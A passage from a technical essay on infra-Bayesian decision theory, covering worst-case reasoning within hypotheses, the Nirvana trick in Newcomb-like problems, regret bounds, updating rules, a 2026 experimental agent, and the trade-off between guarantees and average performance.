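If the agent pays when the predictor expects it to refuse, heads leads to a contradiction and drops out of the sum, leaving only tails, where the agent gets nothing. If the agent refuses when the predictor expects it to pay, heads drops out again, and the agent wins $10,000 on tails. The worst case for each policy is therefore a correct prediction, and paying has the lower loss.

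The same method avoids a mistake that evidential decision theory makes in the XOR blackmail problem. In this problem, a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost the owner $1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict whether the owner will pay, may send a letter asking for $1,000. The letter states that exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. The blackmailer sends the letter only if that statement is true.

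An agent that follows evidential decision theory pays, because paying after such a letter is evidence that there are no termites. But paying doesn't affect whether there are termites, and an owner with a policy of paying receives the letter 99% of the time. If a loss of $1 million counts as 1, the expected loss is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 ≈ 0.011 for paying and 0.01 for refusing. These are also the two policies' worst-case losses in the infra-Bayesian model, so the infra-Bayesian agent refuses. An agent that follows causal decision theory also refuses, but it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

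### When nothing can expose a false prediction

If ε = 0, even an infinite reward doesn't help. Suppose the predictor in the transparent game never fills the large box by mistake. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to always take both boxes, the agent sees that the large box is empty, takes both and gets 1. The agent would take only the large box if it were full, but it never sees it full. The good policy therefore guarantees only 1, the same as always taking both boxes, although it would get 100 if the prediction were correct.

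Transparent boxes and perfect prediction do not always cause this failure. In another version of the game, the predictor leaves the large box empty only if it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is to take only the large box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full, for a total of 101. If the predictor falsely expected this agent to take both boxes on seeing the large one empty, the agent would find it empty and contradict the prediction by taking only that box. The trick works here because the false prediction leads the agent into the situation it concerns, whereas in the version that fails, it keeps the agent out of that situation.

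*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* separates the two cases with a condition called pseudocausality. A problem satisfies it if it has an optimal policy π* such that every policy whose possible histories are all consistent with π* is also optimal. In the version that fails, an agent that always takes both boxes only ever sees an empty box and takes both. That history is consistent with the good policy, but always taking both boxes is far from optimal. The only other optimal policy, always taking one box, fails the test in a similar way.

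When pseudocausality holds, the best worst-case loss in the model converges to the best loss in the original problem as the agent becomes more patient. Policies that are optimal for the model in this limit are also optimal for the original problem. Any chance that the box is filled by mistake restores pseudocausality, though the benefit may take many rounds to appear. With ε = 0.1, the good policy and always taking both have the same worst-case loss in a single round, about 0.90. Over two rounds, the average loss per round falls to 0.81 for the good policy but stays at 0.90 for always taking both.

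Kosoy is inclined to accept the failure that occurs when there is no noise. A learning agent should discard a hypothesis when it observes something the hypothesis rules out, so it makes little sense to expect the agent to keep following the hypothesis's plan for that observation. One critic expects more from learning agents. Kosoy suspects this is provably impossible but has not proved it.

Kosoy and Appel also devised an extension that can mark a contradiction as possible even when its probability is zero. Taking the minimum then avoids these contradictions too, which recovers the good policy. The drawback is that an infinite reward affects the decision even though it has no chance of occurring.

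### The trick under other decision rules

The Nirvana trick depends on taking a minimum. In Newcomb's problem, the agent could instead judge each policy by its highest or average value, and false predictions could be worth plus or minus infinity.

| Score for each policy | False predictions worth +∞ | False predictions worth −∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value | one box 100, both boxes 1 | both policies −∞ |
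| Highest value | both policies +∞ | one box 100, both boxes 1 |
| Average, with weight on both predictions | both policies +∞ | both policies −∞ |

An agent that assumes the best case needs the opposite sign, and with it the agent also takes one box. Newcomb's problem therefore gives no reason to prefer worst-case to best-case reasoning. With the wrong sign, every policy gets the same score, so the agent has no basis for choosing.

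Averaging fails with a reward of either sign, and a finite reward makes the average misleading. Suppose Nirvana is worth 1,000 and the agent is 90% confident that the predictor expects one box. Taking one box averages 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 190, while taking both averages 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1 = 900.1. The agent takes both boxes because it thinks the predictor expects it to take one. The reward was meant to exclude false predictions from the comparison, but under averaging it gives the agent a reason to make the prediction false.

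The same thing can happen when an agent has a single probability distribution over its own actions. In the cosmic ray problem, an agent can go left for 0.4 or right for 0.5, but a cosmic ray occasionally flips its choice and leaves it with 0. The agent is 99.9% sure that it will go left and thinks it would go right only because of a ray. If it follows evidential decision theory, it therefore expects 0 from going right and chooses left.

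If a contradiction is worth 1, going left scores 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.40, while going right scores 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.999. The agent takes the better path, right, but because going right was improbable. Appel points out that the same reasoning could lead an agent to launch nuclear weapons because it was nearly certain that it would not launch them.

The remedy is to assign no probability to the agent's own choice. One distribution then describes an agent that intends to go left and another an agent that intends to go right, each with a 0.1% chance of a ray. Going right scores 0.999 under the first and about 0.50 under the second, so its lowest score is 0.50, compared with 0.40 for going left. The agent still goes right, but now because that path gives a higher reward.

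### Does the trick only hide a zero probability?

Some critics consider the trick needlessly indirect because it adds impossible cases and gives them infinite value so that the minimum ignores them, when one could simply exclude them. On this view, the theory recommends one box only because its designers built that answer in. Evidential decision theory also recommends one box in Newcomb's problem if the agent gives zero probability to false predictions.

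Defenders accept the equivalence for Newcomb's problem but reply that the two approaches differ in counterfactual mugging. After seeing heads, the evidential agent refuses to pay because it compares losing $100 with losing nothing, while the infra-Bayesian agent pays because it compares whole policies from the start.

This reply shows that infra-Bayesianism differs from evidential decision theory, but it doesn't show that the trick contributes to the difference. Someone who crossed out the two false predictions in the counterfactual mugging table would be left with losses of 0.5 and 0.99, and would also pay. The difference comes from choosing a policy before the coin lands.

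Excluding every false prediction does better in the transparent game without mistakes, because it leaves the good policy with its value of 100. The trick excludes only the predictions that the agent's actions could contradict, but each environment still responds only to actions, so a theory of learning in ordinary environments can include these problems.

Kosoy defends the theory mainly by comparing what agents can learn. A classical reinforcement learner learns to take one box if it plays the original Newcomb's problem repeatedly, but it fails to reach the optimal reward in some other repeated games of this kind. An infra-Bayesian agent provably reaches the optimal reward in every such game that satisfies pseudocausality. This argument supports the theory better than its answers to individual puzzles do, although it describes an ideal agent rather than a practical algorithm. When Kosoy made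 the argument, algorithms with good performance bounds existed only for simpler classes of problem, which did not include counterfactual mugging.

The objection would also be weaker if the infinite value followed from the theory instead of being a designer's choice. Appel, who once saw the trick as a hack that happened to work, later concluded that it does follow. Adding members to a set can only lower its minimum or leave it unchanged, so the minimum of the empty set must be at least as high as that of any other set, and by convention it is infinity. If the agent takes a different action from the one a hypothesis specifies, no outcome is consistent with both the hypothesis and the action. The agent's value is then the minimum over an empty set, which is infinity, or 1 in the version of the theory that restricts values to between 0 and 1.

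This explains why false predictions get the highest possible value, but only for an agent that already takes a minimum. For an agent that takes a maximum, the same convention gives the empty set a value of minus infinity, which is the correct sign for best-case reasoning. The derivation is therefore not evidence for the worst-case rule.

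## Worst case within each hypothesis, average across hypotheses

A designer can keep environment C, where every policy earns 1, separate from A and B and give it a probability, instead of raising its value. Infra-Bayesianism does this by grouping environments into hypotheses, taking the minimum within each hypothesis, and then averaging across hypotheses.

### The two-level score

A hypothesis Hᵢ is a set of environments, and a prior ζ gives each hypothesis a weight. A policy's score is

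score(π) = Σᵢ ζ(i) · min V(π, e)

where each minimum runs over the environments e in Hᵢ. Suppose one hypothesis contains A and B and has weight 0.1, while another contains only C and has weight 0.9. S and T each score 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, and U scores 1.2. C adds 0.9 to every policy's score, so the agent chooses U, just as it would without C. (Infra-Bayesian policies are deterministic, so mixtures of S and T play no part here.)

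The score is the policy's lowest value if there is only one hypothesis, and an ordinary average if every hypothesis contains a single environment. Most cases lie in between. Suppose the hypothesis "A or B" has weight 1 − w and the hypothesis "A" has weight w. S then scores 2(1 − w) + 10w = 2 + 8w, T scores 2 and U scores 3. The agent switches from the cautious policy U to S once w exceeds 1/8, which requires only a little confidence in A.

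Kosoy explained on the AI safety podcast AXRP that one can also merge all the hypotheses into a single set. Each member of the merged set is a mixture of environments, one from each hypothesis, weighted by the prior. The minimum over this set equals the two-level score, because the choice of environment from one hypothesis doesn't restrict the choice from another.

### Why a hypothesis contains many environments

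A Bayesian agent's hypotheses are single environments, and the usual guarantees for such an agent assume that the real environment is one of them, which learning theorists call realizability. Kosoy gives two reasons why this assumption fails for an agent in the real world. First, the agent has to calculate with all its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent, but the world contains the agent and perhaps others just as complex. Second, an agent that had a perfect prediction of its own next action could do the opposite, which would make the prediction wrong.

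A set of environments can describe one aspect of the world and leave the rest open. For example, the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit in an infinite sequence is 0 consists of all probability distributions under which those bits are certain to be 0. The odd bits may follow any rule, even one that no computer could calculate. A Bayesian who averages over the possible rules for the odd bits gets a single distribution, which assigns them definite and possibly wrong probabilities. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* gives the example of a household robot. Ordinary probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but only a set of distributions can describe the people around it, who may also react to its past actions.

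Bayesian prediction can work even when its model is wrong. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that a form of Solomonoff induction, which averages over all computable hypotheses, learns that the even bits are 0, whatever the odd bits are. They left open the case where each even bit is 0 with some fixed probability, such as 80%.

It is easier to construct a failure for an agent that acts. Suppose that in every round the agent plays X, which loses nothing, or Y, which loses 1. It then sees a bit, and loses a further 10 if the bit is 1. Its actions don't affect the bits, so X is always better. Each of the agent's hypotheses is that the bits come from a coin with some fixed bias. A foolish policy is to play Y for as long as the bits alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, then play X forever. Whatever the bias, the alternation ends so soon that this policy plays Y fewer than 2.2 times on average,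 so its regret over a long life is negligible in every environment the agent considers. But if the real bits alternate forever, the policy loses 1 unnecessarily in every round.

An agent that maximised its average exactly would not adopt this policy, since Y loses more than it gains under every coin. But exact maximisation is usually intractable. A designer who knows only that an algorithm has low regret on a class of environments cannot predict what it does outside that class.

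### What the agent can count on

Infra-regret compares a policy with the best guarantee that a hypothesis allows:

infra-regret(π, H) = max_π′ min V(π′, e) − min V(π, e)

Both minimums are taken over the environments in H. If H contains A and B, U has an infra-regret of 0 and S has an infra-regret of 1. U's ordinary regret in A is 7, measured against S, but this compares U with an agent that knows it is in A. Infra-regret compares U only with agents that know only that the environment is in H.

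Learnability means the same as for environments, with infra-regret in place of regret: as the agent becomes more patient, its infra-regret must go to zero for every hypothesis in the class. Suppose the agent follows policies that achieve this and the real environment e* belongs to H. Then

V(π, e*) ≥ min V(π, e) = (best guarantee under H) − infra-regret(π, H)

and the last term vanishes. In the long run the agent therefore earns at least what H guarantees. As Kosoy stresses in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), the real environment only has to lie somewhere inside the set, so the agent never needs to identify it.

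Several hypotheses can be true at once, since one set may contain another. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* points out that an agent with low regret on all of them earns at least roughly what the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. The agent can therefore benefit from a favourable environment if some hypothesis describes what makes it favourable.

The agent doesn't need to know which hypotheses are true. If it maximises the two-level score over a countable, learnable class and gives every hypothesis positive weight, its average infra-regret goes to zero. If a hypothesis has weight 0.01, the average is at least a hundredth of that hypothesis's infra-regret, so its infra-regret must go to zero too.

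Bandits, where the agent repeatedly picks one of several arms to pull, show how this learning works. In the infra-Bayesian version, each arm has a set of possible reward distributions, and the environment may use a different one on every pull. Every class of such hypotheses is learnable. The agent only needs to pull the arm with the highest average reward so far and try the others more and more rarely. Suppose arm 2 guarantees an average reward of 0.4. An adversary can make arm 1 look better for a while, but to exploit this it must then lower arm 1's rewards, and the agent switches back to arm 2 once arm 1's average drops below arm 2's. Up to that point, arm 1 has averaged about 0.4 or more per pull.

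Hypotheses with finitely many hidden states are also learnable if they have no traps, the same condition as for ordinary environments. Here, that means the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever the adversary does.

### How coarse a hypothesis can be

The foolish policy shows what a set of environments adds. Suppose first that the agent's only hypothesis is that the bits can be anything. In the worst case, every bit is a 1 and the agent loses 10 a round. To keep the foolish policy playing Y, the adversary would have to show a 0 in every other round, which reduces the agent's loss by 5 a round and adds only 1. The policy therefore has almost no infra-regret and still satisfies the guarantee.

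We can add the hypothesis that every odd-numbered bit is 0 and the others can be anything. An agent that always plays X loses at most 5 a round under this hypothesis. The foolish policy loses 6 a round if the bits alternate, so its infra-regret is 1 a round and it does not learn the new hypothesis.

The hypothesis need not describe the pattern exactly. Suppose the bit is 1 at square-free positions, those not divisible by any perfect square greater than 1, and another foolish policy plays Y as long as the bits follow this pattern. About 60.8% of positions are square-free. Under a much simpler hypothesis, the bit is 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9 and unconstrained at the remaining two thirds. Always playing X then loses at most 6.67 a round. The foolish policy loses 6.08 + 1 = 7.08 a round if the bits follow the square-free pattern, so its infra-regret is at least 0.41 a round. Requiring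 a policy to learn the simple hypothesis therefore rules out the foolish one.

It remains unclear how detailed the hypotheses have to be in practice. A critic of the theory imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. If enough good things then happen that none of its hypotheses predicted, the agent is already earning more reward than those hypotheses guarantee, and it could touch the stove again without violating any regret bound. Kosoy agrees that the bounds don't rule this out, but expects natural learning algorithms to touch the stove only when doing so makes sense under some plausible hypothesis. Kosoy also suspects that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch it now and then, because there will always be some hypothesis under which touching it has a hidden benefit. The stove example seems to me to show that a low-regret guarantee does not ensure the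 sensible behaviour that motivated the theory.

### Updating without reversing the plan

An agent with one distribution can use Bayes' rule to respond to an observation. For an agent with a set of distributions, the obvious method is to apply the rule to each member separately, but this can make the agent abandon a plan that it had good reason to adopt.

Suppose a signal appears with probability 0.5 in A and 0.01 in B. If it appears, the agent plays S, T or U for the usual rewards. Otherwise, the agent has no decision to make and earns 4. Before the agent knows whether the signal will appear, a plan to play S after it is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 in A and 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 4 = 3.98 in B, so its minimum is 3.98. The same calculation gives minimums of 3 for T and 3.5 for U, so the agent plans to play S.

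When the signal appears, updating A and B separately removes the branch without a signal and leaves the original rewards, so the agent now prefers U. This update discards two facts that supported the plan: the signal is fifty times as probable in A as in B, and an agent in B nearly always earns 4 without having to choose.

Multiplying the rewards in each environment by the probability of the signal there would keep the first fact, but this alone makes things worse. The rewards in B shrink almost to zero, so the minimum always falls on B, although the signal is strong evidence for A. The infra-Bayesian update also adds the expected reward from the branches that did not happen. This offset is 0.5 × 4 = 2 in A and 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 in B.

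| Choice after the signal | Separate updating | Scale factor only | Scale factor and offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 10 in A, 2 in B | 5 in A, 0.02 in B | 7 in A, 3.98 in B |
| T | 2 in A, 4 in B | 1 in A, 0.04 in B | 3 in A, 4 in B |
| U | 3 in A, 3 in B | 1.5 in A, 0.03 in B | 3.5 in A, 3.99 in B |
| Highest minimum | U | T | S |

The last column reproduces the values from before the signal, so the agent carries out its plan.

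In general, each member of a hypothesis consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale factor λ and an offset b, and it assigns a policy the value

λ · E_μ[u] + b

where E_μ[u] is the expected utility under μ. After an observation L, the three change as follows:

- μ becomes μ conditional on L, as in Bayes' rule.
- λ becomes λ · μ(L).
- b becomes b + λ · μ(not L) · E_μ[u | not L].

A final step rescales the whole set. In the example, it subtracts 2 from every value and divides the result by 0.5. This gives A a scale factor of 1 and an offset of 0, and B a scale factor of 0.02 and an offset of 3.92. The ranking of S, T and U stays the same, but the numbers are easier to read. The agent's choice hardly affects its value in B, which stays close to 4.

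The divisor, 0.5, also updates the prior over hypotheses by multiplying this hypothesis's weight. If a rival hypothesis with the same prior weight contained only one environment, where the signal had probability 0.1, the odds would move to 5 to 1 in favour of "A or B". When a hypothesis contains only one environment, the divisor is the probability of the observation, and the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

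Unlike a Bayesian update, this update depends on the agent's utility function and on what its policy does in the branches that didn't happen, because both affect the offset, as Kosoy told AXRP. Two agents with the same hypotheses and evidence can therefore update differently if their goals differ.

Why should the agent care about a plan it made before it knew better? Kosoy answers that the same question arises for Bayes' rule, and that consistency suits a learning agent because regret bounds measure its performance from the standpoint of the prior. Kosoy allows exceptions, such as an agent with reason to trust its later reasoning more than its earlier reasoning.

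### Is the agent paranoid?

Critics have objected that an agent that reasons from the worst case would plan around possibilities that sensible people ignore, such as a fatal stroke in the next few seconds, or would treat anything it doesn't understand as the work of a hostile superintelligence.

The main reply is that the agent takes the minimum only within each hypothesis. A hypothesis can limit the probability of a stroke, and an agent that learns this hypothesis plans accordingly. In Kosoy's view, the agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn.

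Hypotheses in which the agent is doomed whatever it does have no effect on its choice, as with C. So if an agent gives some weight to a hypothesis under which a meteor may kill it whatever it does, it acts as if there were no meteor.

Under other hypotheses, the agent risks disaster unless it takes one particular action. If the agent has one such hypothesis for every action, all with equal weight, they cancel out. If the weights are unequal, the agent favours the action that avoids disaster under the most probable of these hypotheses. Appel compares this with AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that would respond in the same way. The problem comes from strange priors rather than from taking a minimum.

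The harder case is a hypothesis under which the agent's actions matter a little. One objector imagined a world where the harm Murphy can do grows with the energy available. An agent might then burn energy to keep Murphy from using it. Let this hypothesis have weight q, and let an ordinary hypothesis have weight 1 − q. Acting normally is worth 1 under the ordinary hypothesis and 0 under the hostile one. Burning energy is worth a under the ordinary hypothesis and b under the hostile one. The agent acts normally if

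(1 − q)(1 − a) > q · b

The left side is the probability of the ordinary hypothesis multiplied by the loss from burning energy under it, and the right side is the probability of the hostile hypothesis multiplied by the gain. If burning energy is worth 0.2 under both hypotheses, the agent burns it only if q is above 0.8.

The agent takes a precaution at a much lower q if it reduces the ordinary value only slightly. If the precaution reduces the ordinary value from 1 to 0.99 and raises the hostile value from 0 to 0.05, the agent takes it whenever q exceeds 1/6. Appel's example is calling one's parents because a meteor might be coming. Appel notes that an agent with time to observe would probably act normally at first and burn energy only if things started to go wrong.

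This reply works only if the ordinary and hostile worlds belong to separate hypotheses. If one hypothesis contains both, acting normally has a minimum of 0 and burning energy has a minimum of 0.2, so the agent burns energy however far-fetched the hostile world is. Appel accepts this. Whether the agent behaves sensibly therefore depends on which possibilities its designer groups together and which the designer assigns probabilities to, and the two-level formula doesn't specify how to make that choice.

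### The first working agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first reinforcement learning agent that uses these rules. A hypothesis is usually an infinite set, but the program needs only the set's corners to compute a minimum. The update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it creates no new corners, and the program can store and update a short list of corners. As a check, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a hypothesis with a single corner and ran it on four two-armed bandits. It behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent with the same prior.

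In the first test of worst-case behaviour, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change before every pull, for reasons the agent doesn't know. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the test starts out certain of one corner of the allowed region. One that is certain the probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 pulls arm 1. In the worst case, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8, and it earns an average of 0.5 less per pull than it would from arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent falls short of the better arm by at most 0.3 per pull on average.

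The comparison is weak evidence against Bayesian agents in general. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior over the allowed region also recommends arm 2, since the average probabilities are 0.5 for arm 1 and 0.6 for arm 2. Arm 2 also doesn't minimise the largest expected regret, which is 0.3 for arm 2 but about 0.19 for a lottery that pulls arm 1 with probability 3/8.

The agent keeps pulling arm 2 even if arm 1 pays more for a long time. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an adversary could be making arm 1 look attractive. The agent also behaves this way because it has only one hypothesis. If it also had the hypothesis that arm 1 always pays with probability at least 0.6, it could learn to pull arm 1 when that was true.

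#### Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor

The second test is Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent takes only the opaque box with probability p. The predictor reads p and has accuracy α, which runs from 0.5 for random guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. It predicts one box with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α, so the agent's expected reward is

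10[p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p)

Raising p increases this reward if 20α − 11 is positive, that is, if the accuracy α is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, taking one box earns $9 on average and taking both earns $2. In simulations with 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box when the accuracy was above the threshold and both when it was below.

This success does not depend on worst-case reasoning. The agent's model already contains the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the agent has nothing to learn, faces no uncertainty that lacks probabilities, and does not need the Nirvana trick. Any agent that maximised expected reward over policies with the same model would make the same choices. The test does show that the program can handle rewards that depend on the policy itself, which standard reinforcement learning does not allow.

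#### The trap bandit

In the third test, the agent must learn which of two arms pays better. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000 on each pull. In a safe world, it doesn't. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm pays better, but assigns no probabilities to "safe" and "risky" and takes the minimum over the two.

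Aryal and colleagues compared it with two kinds of Bayesian agent. The greedy kind always pulls the arm with the highest expected reward. The other uses Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true. They measured regret against the best policy for the actual world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
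|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

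The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. A pull of that arm is then worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 on average, which is 9.6 less than a pull of the other arm. The infra-Bayesian agent's median of 9.6 in mostly risky worlds therefore corresponds to one pull of the trapped arm. The greedy agent with the wrong prior makes about 64 such pulls, as expected if it keeps pulling that arm until the first catastrophe.

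With a correct prior, the greedy Bayesian agent did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. It did much worse only when it started out 99% sure that the world was safe and was nearly always wrong. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the better-paying arm is worth 0.7 − 10q to an agent that gives risky worlds a probability of q, which is below 0.3 whenever q exceeds 4%. Even a Bayesian agent with a vague prior of 50% would therefore have had good reason to avoid the trap. The experiment supports the claim that the infra-Bayesian agent needs no prior for this question, but not the broader claim in the paper's title.

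In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution leads it to pull the worse arm, which adds 0.4 to its regret each time. Its median regret of 39.6 means it pulled that arm 99 times out of 100. It never corrects this, because the worse arm behaves the same in safe and risky worlds and so gives no evidence about the trap.

The medians of 39.6 and 0.4 exaggerate the loss from caution, however, because they leave out the rare risky worlds. Always avoiding the higher-reward arm loses 0.4 per pull in 99% of worlds, or about 0.40 on average. Always pulling it loses 9.6 per pull in 1% of worlds, or about 0.10 on average. Caution therefore loses about four times as much on average, rather than the hundred times as much that the medians suggest.

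So far the program handles only problems without states, where an action has no effect on later rounds, and it requires finitely many outcomes and a small set of hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues also note that their regret bounds are linear, so the total loss can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Regret bounds that grow more slowly

Linear regret is unavoidable in the interval bandit if the benchmark is an agent that knows the real probabilities. Much better bounds are possible when the benchmark is the guarantee that a true hypothesis offers. Appel and Kosoy prove such bounds in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. In each of T rounds, the agent picks an action, sees an observation and receives a reward. A hypothesis M gives a credal set for each action, and the environment may choose any distribution from that set, even in response to what happened in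 earlier rounds. If M guarantees at most v_M per round, the regret is

T · v_M − (expected total reward)

in the worst environment that M allows. The paper counts a class of hypotheses as learnable if some algorithm keeps this regret below a constant times Tᵖ for every hypothesis in the class, with p below 1. The average regret per round then goes to zero.

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm combines a predictor with a rule for choosing actions. The rule picks a lottery over actions such that, for every hypothesis, either the hypothesis implies a payoff little higher than the agent expects to earn, or the lottery is likely to produce evidence that distinguishes the hypothesis from the current prediction. An agent that follows the rule therefore cannot keep losing for long without learning something.

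The predictor works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against any prediction that the hypothesis rules out. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If a true hypothesis kept disagreeing with the predictions, its bettor would eventually own more than all the money in the market. This is impossible, so the disagreements must shrink toward zero. For a finite class of n hypotheses, the total error is at most ln(2n/δ) with probability 1 − δ. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, this is about 12, however many rounds there are.

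Predictions can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too high. Suppose the hypothesis is that an arm yields a reward of at least 0.7, the arm actually yields 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. Since 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis, its bettor has no reason to bet against the prediction. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever rewards fall short of the predictions. A Bayesian predictor doesn't need one, because a precise hypothesis would rule out 0.9.

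The paper applies this method to two kinds of problem. The first is robust linear bandits, where Z numbers describe each hypothesis and a linear equation determines which distributions the hypothesis allows. The regret bound grows with √T, as Kosoy's earlier bound does, but it is proportional to Z instead of Z². When Z is 20, this factor is 20 instead of 400.

The other application is to robust MDPs that the agent plays in episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions. After T episodes, the regret is at most of order

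H · √(S³AT)

up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew with T^(2/3). When the number of episodes rises a hundredfold, the new bound on average regret per episode falls to a tenth, and the earlier one to a little over a fifth. The improvement may take a long time to appear, because the new bound depends more heavily on the number of states. After allowing for the different limits that the two results place on rewards, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only when T exceeds S⁷A. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 40 million episodes.

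These bounds limit how much experience the agent needs, but the algorithm is not computationally efficient. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret that grows with √T. One such algorithm exists for two-player zero-sum games, which are equivalent to robust MDPs, but it has to observe the opponent's actions. In a robust MDP, the agent would have to see which distribution the environment chose at each step, whereas it normally sees only the outcome.

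## What a worst-case guarantee costs in average performance

In the trap bandit, the cautious policy lost about four times as much on average as the bold one when most environments were safe. For environments A and B, one can compute the whole trade-off exactly by finding, for each t, the highest average performance of any policy that guarantees at least t in both.

### The trade-off in the running example

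Suppose A and B have equal weight. An agent that plays S with probability p and T otherwise averages

½(2 + 8p) + ½(4 − 2p) = 3 + 3p

The agent can leave out U, because the mixture with p = 0.2 beats U in both environments. The average rises with p, but the value in B falls. A guarantee of t requires 4 − 2p ≥ t, so p can be at most (4 − t)/2. At that limit the average is

3 + 3(4 − t)/2 = 9 − 1.5t

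for any t from 2 to 3.6. Above 3.6, the value in A drops below t.

| Guarantee | Probability of S | Value in A | Value in B | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 1 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 2.5 | 0.75 | 8 | 2.5 | 5.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 3.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| 3.6 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

A guarantee of 2 does not lower the average, because S has the highest average and never earns less than 2. Each further unit of guarantee requires lowering p by 0.5, which gains 1 in B and loses 4 in A, so the average falls by (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5.

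If the agent cannot randomise, guaranteeing 3 lowers its average by 3 instead of 1.5. U is the only deterministic policy with that guarantee, and it averages 3, compared with 4.5 when the agent can randomise.

### Why the last units of guarantee cost the most

Let F(t) be the highest average that a policy can have while guaranteeing t. Suppose one policy guarantees t₁ and averages F(t₁), and another guarantees t₂ and averages F(t₂). An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between them averages (F(t₁) + F(t₂))/2, and its expected return is at least (t₁ + t₂)/2 in every environment. So F((t₁ + t₂)/2) is at least (F(t₁) + F(t₂))/2. The same argument works for other odds, so F is concave, and each further unit of guarantee lowers the highest possible average by at least as much as the one before.

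In the example, each unit of guarantee lowers average performance by the same amount only because the agent has just two policies worth mixing. Suppose we add a policy M that earns 7 in A and 3.2 in B. Mixing S with M raises the guarantee from 2 to 3.2 and lowers average performance by 0.75 per unit of guarantee. Raising the guarantee further, up to 3.72, requires mixing M with T and lowers average performance by about 2.6 per unit. A designer who asks for the highest possible guarantee always accepts this higher rate of loss for the last units.

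The loss in average performance also depends on the prior. If A has probability z > 0.2, each unit of guarantee above 2 lowers the average by 5z − 1. A guarantee of 3 therefore lowers it by 3.5 at z = 0.9 and by 0.5 at z = 0.3. At z = 0.2, the least favourable prior, raising the guarantee does not lower the average, because every mixture of S and T has the same average.

S has a higher average than any mixture of S and T whenever the probability of A is above 0.2. Someone who starts from equal weights should therefore give up average value for a guarantee only if they suspect that their estimate of 0.5 for A is too high by more than 0.3.

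Enlarging the class can only increase the loss in average performance from guaranteeing a given minimum. Suppose we add an environment where S earns −6 and the other two policies earn 4, but give it zero prior probability in the average. The agent could previously guarantee 2 without lowering its average. To do so now, it must play S with probability at most 0.2, which lowers its average over A and B by 2.4, from 6 to 3.6.

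### When there is nothing to trade

A policy that is best in every environment, such as one that wins with certainty in all of them, has both the highest average and the highest minimum. Bordais and Raskin show that a policy that is nearly certain to win on average is also nearly certain to win in every environment. If d is the smallest weight that the prior gives any environment, a policy that wins with an average probability of at least 1 − dε wins with probability at least 1 − ε in each one. A lower probability in any single environment would pull the average below 1 − dε.

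In their card game with two equally likely decks, a policy that wins 99% of the time on average must win at least 98% of the time with each deck. But if one deck has a prior probability of only 1%, a policy can lose every time with that deck and still average 99%. The bound is therefore useful only if the average falls short of 100% by less than the smallest prior probability. It gives no worst-case guarantee for an infinite class, because the prior probabilities have no positive minimum.

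Information can also shrink the trade-off. If the agent can first draw a card from the deck that differs between A and B, playing S after type 1 and T after type 2 guarantees 3.33 and averages 5.33. Without the card, an agent with the same guarantee averages 4. With more cards, the guarantee approaches 4 and the average can approach 7, which is what the agent would get if it knew the environment. Giving up average performance for a guarantee makes most sense when the agent must act before it can learn.

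### Objectives between the average and the minimum

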